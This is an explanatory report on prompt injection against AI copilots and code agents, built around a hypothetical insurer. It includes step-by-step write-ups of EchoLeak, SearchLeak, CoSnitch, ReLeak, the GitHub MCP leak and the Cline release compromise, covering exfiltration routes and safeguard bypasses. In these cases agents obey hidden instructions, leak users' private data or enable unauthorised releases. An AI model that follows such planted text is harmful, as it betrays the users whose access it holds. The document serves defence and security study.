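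David C is concerned that security professionals who see a familiar flaw will expect a familiar fix. A database has definite rules about what counts as an instruction, and a parameterised query enforces them, but an LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a parser can use SQL's grammar to separate code from data, whereas natural language has no grammar that marks some sentences as commands to the machine and others as content.

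NIST and the NCSC disagree less than this suggests. NIST compares the causes of the two attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues also advise designers to assume that prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted input. The NCSC warns about the remedy, and its argument is stronger there because natural language has no equivalent of the parameterised query. David C also notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

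### The argument that some risk will remain

The case against a complete fix rests on four premises:

1. An LLM receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens.
2. Any separation between them is learned, and nothing enforces it.
3. Learned behaviour fails on some inputs.
4. Attackers can search for those inputs.

If all four are true, some risk remains wherever a model reads untrusted text.

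Engineers could build models that handle data separately from instructions. Preamble proposed early on that tokens be divided into trusted and untrusted ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists other possibilities, such as "non-executable data blocks" and attention mechanisms that take account of where text came from. (Attention is the process by which an LLM combines information from different tokens.) In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) proved that perfect prevention is impossible for a broad class of models. Their proof does not cover designs that enforce separation, such as models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or systems in which an outside program decides which actions to allow.

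So the argument does not apply to every possible AI system, but most of the work Wexcombe wants done requires untrusted text to affect the result. The code agent could not fix a bug if the bug report had no influence on it. Once the text can influence the model, even a label that no attacker can forge helps only as far as the model has learned to act on it. An outside program can block a forbidden payment whatever the model outputs, but it cannot stop the model from writing a false summary.

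The proof itself is narrower than its conclusion sounds. It considers how accurately anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by examining the model's internal representations. When the two kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e=\frac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0, when the two sets of representations have the same distribution, to 1, when they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even an ideal detector would be wrong 1% of the time. The overlap is easy to show for single tokens, because the word "please" starts out as the same vector in a system prompt and in a stranger's email. Pant and colleagues assume some overlap in the deeper representations that determine what the model does.

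The security property in the proof is also weak, because it only requires a system to make the same decision when someone re-encodes an untrusted message without changing its meaning. An agent that obeyed every malicious email, in any encoding, would satisfy it. The proof rules out a guarantee of that property within a shared architecture, but it does not establish how often a well-trained model would fail.

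**Learned separation.** Developers train models to rank sources by authority, so that the system prompt outweighs the user and a web page has no authority. Nothing enforces this ranking, but that would hardly matter if a model learned it perfectly. The training appears to help. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that, for most of the agents tested, standard injected commands caused a file leak in no more than 2% of attempts.

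Ye and colleagues also found that the models relied more on how text sounded than on its label. They trained a simple classifier to work out from a model's internal state which role, such as user or tool, the model was assigning to each token. The training text was identical under each role label, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user's message but was labelled as tool output. The classifier's "user" score would have been near zero for a model that relied on labels, but it was between 78.7% and 87.6% for three models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

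Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist many injections by recognising familiar attacks, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar ones. They infer this from today's models, and better training might teach the ranking more reliably. Such training would still not help the handler who pasted in a hostile paragraph, because the paragraph is labelled as coming from the user.

**Failure on some inputs.** Perhaps a model could become so reliable that nobody can find a failure. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is strong evidence that failures have become rare, but it cannot show that there are none. If the scenarios were a random sample, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still get through all 129 about one time in twenty. The same model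 failed in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, where attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that also suggests some failures will remain, because it holds that some prompt can trigger any behaviour with a nonzero probability.

**Searching.** Attackers have to spend time looking for a failure, and a defender may notice them. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason. But some attempts are very cheap. If each hostile email had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one in 1,000 would work is

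$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who keeps sending the same email may do worse than this, and one who learns from each failure can do much better. Willison's *Prompt injection* describes an experiment in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

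Even a very low failure rate may not be good enough, although companies accept spam filters that miss some spam and employ people who occasionally fall for scams. Willison argues that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, since a motivated attacker will find the remaining 1%. Anthropic likewise calls a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk".

Whether it is good enough depends on how much harm one success would do. At a success rate of 0.1%, 1,000 hostile emails would produce one success on average. Wexcombe could accept that if the result were a strange draft that a handler deletes, but probably not if it were the release of thousands of claims files. The risk will not be zero, but it doesn't follow that every use of an LLM is unsafe.

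### Confused deputies

If the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, the main concern becomes what it is authorised to do. David C therefore suggests treating prompt injection as a version of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more privileges than the attacker misuses them on the attacker's behalf.

Hardy tells the original story, from the computer company Tymshare, in *The Confused Deputy*. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler overwrote the file, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

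Hardy explains that the compiler had one kind of authority from the user who ran it and another from the system, and no way to keep them apart. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have solved the problem, because the folder held other sensitive files. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that capability when it wrote the output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

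Wexcombe's copilot is in much the same position as the compiler, because it reads a stranger's email while holding the handler's permissions. But Tymshare's programmers could change the compiler to use the right authority for each file. An LLM's output can depend on everything in its context, with no reliable record of whose words led to which tool call. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" for this reason, and thinks designers can reduce the risk and the damage but not remove the flaw.

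Part of Hardy's remedy can still be applied in the software around the model. David C recommends a rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. While reading a stranger's email, a copilot would lose access to other customers' claims. The Record notes that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents." David C also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

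### What AI developers have said

The leading developers have mostly taken a similar view. When OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Later that month Meta published design rules for agents, to apply until research made it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, so Meta did not rule out a solution.

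In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It said the nature of the attack made deterministic security guarantees difficult, but it expected continual testing and retraining to reduce the risk. The Decoder, a technology news site, objected to the comparison with scams, arguing that users can learn to recognise a scam but only OpenAI can repair its own model. It accused the company of shifting responsibility onto users. The criticism is partly fair, because OpenAI does ask users to limit what the agent can reach and to check its actions. But most of OpenAI's statement concerns its own defences, including an automated attacker trained to find new injections before outsiders do.

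Anthropic has reported some of the lowest failure rates but has not claimed to have eliminated prompt injection. When it published results for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it said that no browser agent was immune. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic says it improved its safeguards before releasing its browser agent more widely, but warns that instructions hidden in a web page or email can still redirect the agent.

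## Indirect prompt injection against copilots

Anyone who knows a claims handler's address can send an email that Wexcombe's copilot may later read with the handler's permissions. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly showed that a stranger's text could make Microsoft's Copilot products leak their users' data. Microsoft fixed the flaws behind four prominent cases (EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak), but the team that found EchoLeak later found three more ways to extract data from the same product.

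### The first systematic account

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it. Earlier work had assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves web pages or documents, people who have never used it can write text that reaches the model. They compared processing such text to running a stranger's program.

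Greshake and colleagues sort attacks by how the injected text reaches the model. In passive methods, the attacker puts the text on a website or in a code repository, where a search may retrieve it. In active methods, the attacker sends it to the target, for example by email. In user-driven methods, the attacker tricks people into entering it themselves, perhaps by copying a passage from a web page. An attacker can also hide the text from the user. When the researchers put invisible instructions on a page and opened it beside Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, the instructions still affected the model.

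The paper describes six threats: data theft, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. A repair firm could send an email containing instructions that make the copilot give Wexcombe's handlers a false summary of a dispute, direct them to a fraudulent website or stop producing useful answers. Greshake and colleagues also warned of worms, because an assistant that reads and sends email could pass the instructions on to other people.

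The researchers demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built around OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft had only recently announced its office copilot, so they could only predict that attackers would use email to steal data from it.

### From an email to a stolen document

Suppose a repair firm wants to see what its rivals charge Wexcombe. An attack would go through five steps:

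1. The firm sends a handler an email that contains an instruction for the copilot.
2. Days later, the handler asks the copilot which kitchen repairs are waiting for approval. The search finds the email relevant and adds it to the context.
3. The model follows the instruction as if the handler had given it, since it has no reliable way to separate instructions from data.
4. The copilot uses the handler's permissions to collect the rival firms' quotes.
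5. The copilot's response causes some software to contact the firm's server and hand over the quotes.

The last step may happen when a browser loads an image, without the copilot sending a message. The browser requests the image from a web address, and the server at that address can record the request. If the address contains part of a confidential quote, the server receives that text too.

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim does not have to open a message, follow a link or approve anything. The victim still has to use the copilot, but any ordinary question that retrieves the attacker's email can trigger the attack. Warning users about suspicious links does not help because the victim never sees one.

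| Step | A defence that could break it | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger supplies text | Scan incoming material, or keep outsiders' mail out of the copilot's search | Scanners miss some attacks, and handlers need to search outsiders' mail |
| A request retrieves the text | Filter the search by sender or source | The most relevant document may come from an outsider |
| The model follows the text | Train the model to disregard instructions in retrieved material | The training does not work every time |
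| The copilot uses the victim's access | Reduce its permissions while it reads a stranger's text | It can no longer combine that text with internal files |
| Data leaves | Block automatic requests to outside servers | Every feature that produces output needs its own check |

A defence that worked perfectly at any one step would stop this theft. The final step is a good place to defend because ordinary software can restrict network connections, whatever the model outputs. Restricting them also removes the way to send data out, which is one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, along with private data and untrusted content. But it would not prevent a false summary, or stop a handler from sending out a draft that contains a rival's quote.

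### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a set of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal data by sending one email. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and the public learned of it in June. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the finders' account. Only employees could use Copilot, but it searched their mailboxes, which were open to senders outside the organisation. Aim Labs showed that questions on various topics could bring its email into the context. The attack then got past four protections:

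- **The injection classifier.** Microsoft scanned for what it calls cross-prompt injection attacks, or XPIA. The scanner missed the email, whose instructions could pass for instructions to its human recipient.
- **Link removal.** Copilot removed links and images that pointed to outside websites, but it failed to recognise some ways of writing them.
- **The content security policy.** This is a list of places from which a browser may load material for a page. It kept the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly. However, the list included Microsoft Teams, and a Teams service would fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf.
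- **Source references.** Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, but the email could make it leave itself out. A user who checked the references would then have found no sign of the stranger's message.

The first of these protections is meant to detect an attack, while the next two are meant to stop data from leaving. The browser enforced the content security policy correctly, but the policy allowed requests to an address because it belonged to Microsoft, even though the service there could forward a request to anyone.

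Ravia says the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chat messages, retrieved files and the names of the user and organisation. As far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting could have prevented it. A company could still have reduced the possible damage by limiting which files employees could open.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) of George Washington University, who were not among the flaw's finders, later published a case study of it, *EchoLeak*, through the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Their title describes EchoLeak as the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" here means that the researchers who found the flaw attacked a product in commercial use, since Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers had been affected.

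### What "LLM scope violation" means

Ravia introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for the central failure in EchoLeak, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. This is a confused deputy problem, because an email from outside the organisation caused Copilot to pick out the organisation's private information.

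Ravia classes EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection but argues that defenders also need narrower categories. Ravia compares this to buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. Once engineers had identified stack overflows as a distinct type, they could develop a specific protection, the stack canary. Similarly, a defence against scope violations could check which data an outsider's text is causing the model to use, without judging whether the text looks malicious.

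Many honest emails, however, can't be answered without internal data. If a repair firm asks when Wexcombe will pay its invoice, the handler may want the copilot to check the payment records and draft an answer. Ravia's stricter statement, that an outside email should not be able to "relate to privileged data", would rule this out. A workable rule would have to allow the firm's own payment date but exclude its rivals' quotes, and it would depend on who receives the answer. Ravia says Aim Labs has developed a guardrail against scope violations, but gives no figures for how many attacks it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks.

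### SearchLeak

SearchLeak affected the enterprise search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The data security company Varonis disclosed it on June 15, 2026, after Microsoft had fixed it. The attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which contained a search request. When a user opened the link, Copilot carried out the request without the user typing anything.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three failures. First, Copilot treated text in the link as an instruction, although the feature needed only a search query. Second, the page neutralised web code in Copilot's answer only after the answer was complete, so the browser could request an image while displaying the unfinished answer. Third, the content security policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search would fetch an outside address given to it.

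Varonis stresses that the attack needed all three. The first let the attacker control the answer, the second stopped the page from neutralising the image, and the third let the browser contact the attacker's server. The Bing failure closely resembles the Teams failure in EchoLeak, and Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025.

In the demonstration, the attack sent an email's subject line outside the organisation. Subject lines sometimes contain login codes. Varonis says an attacker could also have obtained email text, meeting details and files that Copilot had indexed, limited to what the victim had permission to access.

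Microsoft gave the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical, but its score was only 6.5 out of 10, which The Next Web attributes to the click that the attack required. One report had given 7.5, but The Next Web found 6.5 in both Microsoft's record and the US National Vulnerability Database. The click alone could explain the difference. Under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a flaw that is easy to exploit over the internet, needs no account, and exposes a lot of data without changing any would normally score 7.5 if the victim did nothing and 6.5 if the victim had to act.

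Varonis advises security teams to look for Copilot links that contain web code and to review every permitted site that fetches addresses supplied by others. It also says software should clean an AI response before displaying any of it. These measures protect better than its advice that users inspect links. Varonis says the link led to a trusted Microsoft domain, so ordinary anti-phishing tools did not block it.

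### Whether SearchLeak is indirect injection

The link in SearchLeak put an outsider's text where the user's own request would normally go. The user did not write or knowingly submit that text, and the leaked data was the user's. Both facts suggest that the attack was an indirect injection.

Greshake and colleagues would also count SearchLeak as indirect, because their methods include user-driven injection. The NIST taxonomy is less helpful, since the attacker had neither resource control nor query access, but used a link to make the victim's browser submit the query under the victim's account.

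An incident record should also show that the text came through a link, because the route affects the choice of defence. Scanning the copilot's index would not help, but the software could display a request that arrives through a link and wait for the user to submit it.

### CoSnitch and ChatMate

Varonis disclosed the CoSnitch flaw in August 2026 after investigating Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. People sometimes discuss CoSnitch alongside EchoLeak and SearchLeak, but the security vendor Hexnode notes that the published research does not show that the flaw affected Microsoft 365 Copilot.

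The main attack again required one click on a link. According to United Nations University, the researchers found it by repeatedly asking Copilot why it had blocked an action, until its answers showed them how to bypass the block. The flaw, CVE-2026-24301, had a severity score of 8.8. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot revealed its own flaw, one link read your inbox* (2026) reports that it could expose a user's inbox.

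CoSnitch also involved Copilot's memory, which keeps information from one conversation to the next. Hexnode says that when a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, the page could add the attacker's instructions to that memory, where they could influence later conversations until someone removed them. This route is clearly indirect injection, because the instructions came from a page that Copilot read.

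Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on August 18, 2026, according to Varonis' *CoSnitch*. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. Users can also inspect and delete what Copilot has stored, which is worth doing after an attack because a patch that prevents new entries may not remove old ones.

Microsoft 365 Copilot has also had memory flaws. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes flaws in both the business and consumer products, including some that combined lasting instructions with data theft. Microsoft has patched these under CVE-2026-24299.

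An attacker may also be able to control a conversation while it is going on. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) reports an attack that began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The researchers could then send Copilot further requests, read its answers and decide what to ask next. In EchoLeak, the attacker had to choose the instructions before knowing what was in the victim's files. An attacker with live control could first find out what is there and then request the most valuable material.

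### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They came from the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs because the network security company Cato Networks had bought Aim Security. Each attack began with an email that the victim did not need to open. When the victim asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions. The attacks differed in how the data left:

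| Route | Boundary that failed | CVE number | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter, which writes and runs programs for the user | A sandbox that was supposed to have no network access sent data to an outside server | CVE-2026-78501 | September 17 |
| Files that Copilot created | Microsoft's background processing followed a link in a saved file and passed on the data in it | CVE-2026-124132 | November 11 |
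| Images in answers | Bing fetched an outside address that contained the data | CVE-2026-124115 | November 15 |

The dates come from *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the code interpreter and roughly three months to fix each of the other flaws. Faisal adds that Microsoft's protections against cross-prompt injection blocked none of the three attacks.

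The attack through saved files is especially hard for a user to notice. In Cato's tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if nobody opened the file, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026). A security tool that monitored only the user's browser would have missed the transfer, because the request came from Microsoft's servers.

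The code interpreter failure is the most serious of the three for anyone who relies on a supplier's assurances. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that such sandboxes had no incoming or outgoing network traffic. A customer could reasonably have expected this isolation to hold even if an email manipulated the model. The flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6. Agents that companies build with two other Microsoft products can also use the interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

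### How the cases compare

| Case | What the user had to do | Data at risk | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Use Copilot normally | Anything in Copilot's context | Fixed it in May 2025, about four months after the report |
| SearchLeak | Click a link | Mail, meetings and indexed files open to the user | Fixed it before disclosure in June 2026 and rated it critical |
| CoSnitch | Click a link; for the memory route, have Copilot summarise a web page | The user's inbox in the consumer product | Fixed it on its servers in August 2026, about eight months after the report |
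| ReLeak | Use Copilot normally | Confidential data that Copilot could reach with the user's permissions | Fixed the three routes on its servers between September and November 2026 |

An attack that needs a click is less certain to succeed, but its consequences can still be serious. CoSnitch needed a click and still scored 8.8, higher than ReLeak's zero-click attack through the code interpreter. A company can also try to stop such an attack by training its staff or blocking the link, whereas EchoLeak and ReLeak left customers dependent on Microsoft.

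The ReLeak fixes closed three ways for data to leave. Such fixes are worthwhile because they stop a known attack even if the model still follows injected instructions, but they may leave a similar route open elsewhere. Varonis described Bing's role in SearchLeak in June 2026, and Cato reported a comparable route through Bing later that summer. Antipov points out that the newer attack no longer needed a click.

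Adding features to a copilot makes data leaks harder to control. Suppose each feature that can send data had an independent 10% chance of containing an undiscovered flaw. With three features, the chance of at least one flaw would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With ten, it would be about 65%. Real features share code and reviewers, so their flaws are not independent, but each added feature still gives the supplier another place to check. A year after EchoLeak, Cato judged that "too little progress has been made."

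That judgement is fair about how the model handles untrusted text, since the ReLeak emails again got past Microsoft's filters. This does not show that the filters are useless, because Cato published the attacks that worked, and its results do not show how many others the filters stopped. Cato and Varonis also sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. Microsoft's patches are good evidence that the flaws were real, but little evidence of how often an ordinary attacker would have succeeded.

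### Demonstrations and criminal use

All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and none of the published accounts identifies a criminal who used one or a company that lost data. The evidence varies from case to case:

- **EchoLeak:** Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected, according to Ravia.
- **SearchLeak:** Varonis describes its own demonstration and mentions no real victims.
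- **CoSnitch:** Varonis says it has seen no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.
- **ReLeak:** Cato knows of no affected customers or real attacks.

Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is the strongest of these because Microsoft runs the service and can examine records that outsiders cannot see. Varonis and Cato can report only what they have come across. The subheading of Faisal's article attributes the assurance about ReLeak to Microsoft, but the body attributes it only to Cato.

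A successful theft might also go unnoticed. The victim of EchoLeak would have seen an answer with no reference to the malicious email, and the request carrying the data would have gone to a Microsoft address. Some evidence would probably remain, such as the email in the mailbox or, in one of the ReLeak attacks, the file that Copilot had saved, but an investigator would need a reason to look for it. The absence of known victims therefore makes widespread abuse of these flaws unlikely but does not rule out a few careful thefts.

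Greshake and colleagues expected prompt injection to appeal to criminals because it needs less technical skill and less knowledge of the model than other attacks on machine learning. Writing an instruction in an email does take little skill, but getting data out of a well-defended copilot has been much harder. Aim Labs had to get past several protections and find a Microsoft service that would forward the data. Criminals who can steal a password with an ordinary phishing email may see little reason to bother.

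Such flaws may be getting easier to find, however. In their work on ReLeak, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that generated test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next tests. Criminals with similar tools would need less expertise to search for more flaws of this kind.

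## Injected instructions and tampered tools in code agents

A code agent can do more damage than a copilot because it runs commands, often with a programmer's credentials. Wexcombe's agent could delete the test database, add a hidden flaw to the claims website or copy the passwords for other systems. The attack on Copilot needed a Microsoft service to forward the stolen data, but an agent with a command line and internet access can send a file directly.

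### What a code agent reads

GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code. They keep a project's files and their history in a repository. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually open an issue, which is a bug report or request, or submit a pull request, which is a proposed code change that the project's maintainers accept or reject.

| Material | Who can write it | How it affects the agent |
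|---|---|---|
| Issues and comments | Usually anyone with an account, if the project is public | The agent sorts new issues or fixes a reported bug |
| Pull requests | Outside contributors | The agent reviews the proposed change |
| Documentation and notes in the code | The maintainers, and anyone whose changes they accepted | The agent reads them to learn how the code works |
| Dependencies, which are packages of other people's code | The package's authors, or someone who has stolen their credentials | The agent installs and runs them |
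| Tool descriptions and results | The operator of the tool server | The software adds them to the context |
| Configuration and rule files | Whoever supplied the project folder | The model follows the rules, or the software around it runs commands in the files |

GitHub does not display HTML comments, which authors often use for notes and form-filling guidance, but most agents receive them with the rest of the text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) points out that a maintainer and the maintainer's agent can therefore read different versions of the same issue.

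Configuration files can do harm even if the model never follows a hostile instruction. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q Developer, the company's coding assistant. If a programmer opened and agreed to trust a malicious project, the software could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files. This put cloud credentials at risk, according to SC Media, and AWS released a patch on May 12, 2026, about three weeks after learning of the flaw. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws involving configuration in Git, the program that tracks changes to code. They affected seven code agents, and four were still unpatched when the article appeared in September.

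### How one agent can affect every user

Many companies have a build system that automatically tests, packages and publishes new code. The system uses tokens, which work like passwords for programs. If Wexcombe offers customers a phone app, the token for publishing updates may be more useful to an attacker than anything else on a programmer's laptop. Someone who stole it could release an altered app under Wexcombe's name, and customers' phones would install it as an ordinary update. An attacker could also alter the app without the token, by getting the agent to make a small change to the source code that nobody notices before release.

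Open-source software can spread the damage further because other companies build it into their own products. A planted issue that deceives one maintainer's agent could harm companies that don't use AI.

### Azure DevOps and GitHub

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code and managing work on it. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 22, 2026) reported that instructions hidden in the service could make code agents retrieve sensitive data with a developer's permissions. Microsoft offers a tool server that connects agents to Azure DevOps. According to Microsoft, GitHub Copilot can use it to read pull requests, edit work items (records of tasks and bugs), and search work items, wikis and code. The same connection can therefore give an agent both an attacker's instructions and the confidential files the attacker wants.

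Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the UK's environment department, calls this risk a confused deputy problem. According to the guidance, administrators can restrict the server to certain areas, such as work items. This would keep a deceived agent away from the source code, but the agent might still reach a confidential bug report, because that report and the malicious one may both be work items.

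The security company Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar attack on GitHub's tool server more than a year earlier, in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). In the demonstration, a user with one public repository and several private ones asked Claude to look at the public project's open issues, one of which contained planted instructions. Claude, which had access to all the repositories, copied private information into a pull request on the public project, where anyone could read it. The information included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and the user's salary. By default, the Claude application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow every call.

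Nobody had tampered with GitHub's server, and the user had given the agent permission to open both kinds of repository. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. The rule would have prevented this leak but would also stop an agent from making a legitimate change across two projects.

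GitHub (2025) announced in August that its server would inspect tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and other credentials, which closes off a common way to steal them. This inspection would not have caught the leak in the demonstration, because a salary and a relocation plan are not credentials.

### The attack on Cline

In February 2026, an attack on an agent that sorted bug reports led to an unauthorised software release. Cline, a company that makes a code agent, describes the attack in its *Post-mortem* (2026). From December 21, 2025, an automatic job had Claude read every new issue on the company's GitHub project. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude could run commands while analysing it. The job ran in a temporary environment and had no permission to change the source code. But it shared a cache, a store of files that jobs reuse, with the nightly release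 job, which had access to the publishing credentials. Someone who took control of the issue-reading job could therefore tamper with files that the release job would later use.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, but Cline did not act until he made it public on February 9. It then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. On February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a prompt injection in the title of a GitHub issue.

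The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users had not requested. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data. Willison (2026) suggests that the attacker could have done far more harm with the same access.

Cline removed the AI jobs that sorted issues and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular build job. Its staff must now check that an old credential has stopped working, because the npm page they had relied on showed no active tokens while the exposed one still worked.

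### Tampered extensions and tool descriptions

An attacker can also tamper with the assistant itself. In July 2025, someone used a GitHub token with overly broad permissions to add malicious code to Amazon Q Developer's extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code would run when the extension started and was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line assistant. Because the code came in an official update, programmers could be exposed without opening a suspicious project.

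A syntax error stopped the code from working, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. AWS revoked the token, withdrew the version and released a clean one, 1.85.0. SC Media quotes the attacker as saying that the planted code was a deliberately defective "wiper", or program that erases data. The syntax error is consistent with that claim, but it could also have been a mistake.

Attackers can also put instructions to the model in a tool's description, which becomes part of the agent's context. This is called tool poisoning. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that the model receives tool descriptions before the user has typed anything. Chu cites preliminary research by Hou and colleagues that found tool poisoning in 5% of the open-source MCP servers they analysed, and flaws that let an attacker run commands in 43%.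 Another study found 47 malicious servers on public registries that stole credentials, ran code or altered results.

Chu also counts the Postmark incident as tool poisoning. A compromised server added the attacker as a hidden recipient of outgoing emails. This kind of theft works without deceiving the model, because the server would copy the email even if the agent called the tool exactly as the user wanted. Checking tool descriptions for hostile instructions would therefore not prevent it.

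### Nx and the malware that used AI tools

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several packages from Nx, a set of open-source development tools. According to the Nx team's account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), a flaw in an automated job that checked pull request titles allowed text in a title to run as a command. The attackers used this flaw to steal Nx's npm token. This was conventional command injection, with no AI model interpreting the attackers' text.

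The malicious versions of Nx were available for four hours. Nx had about 6 million installs a week, so at an even rate about 140,000 would have happened in that time, though not all would have fetched a malicious version. A script in the packages searched users' machines for sensitive data, tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* says the attackers stole thousands of developers' credentials. It relates the use of AI tools to "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on a victim's machine. StepSecurity describes the attack as the first known case of malware using developers' AI assistants in this way.

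The Nx attack was clearly a supply-chain attack, because the victims had installed a tampered version of a trusted package. It was also prompt injection in a broad sense, because the malware gave AI tools instructions that their users had not authorised. It does not fit Willison's narrower definition, because the malware supplied the whole prompt instead of inserting text into someone else's. The AI tools were not obviously confused deputies either, because the malware already had the user's access and could have searched the same files without them.

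"A supply-chain attack that misused AI tools" is therefore the better description, and it also points to the right defence. Scanning issues and documents for hostile instructions would not have protected anyone who installed the package. The tampered Amazon Q extension was similar, since its code was also meant to call an AI assistant on the user's machine. At Cline the order was reversed, and the attacker used prompt injection to get into the supply chain.

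### How often attacks succeed

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.4 model on 20 real open-source projects. In each project they planted code that would send a secret to an outside server, and they used two ways of hiding that code. They also varied the task, the wording of the request and the extra guidance given to the agent, for a total of 20 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 1,920 runs. An attack counted as successful if a mock server received the secret.

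| Task | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
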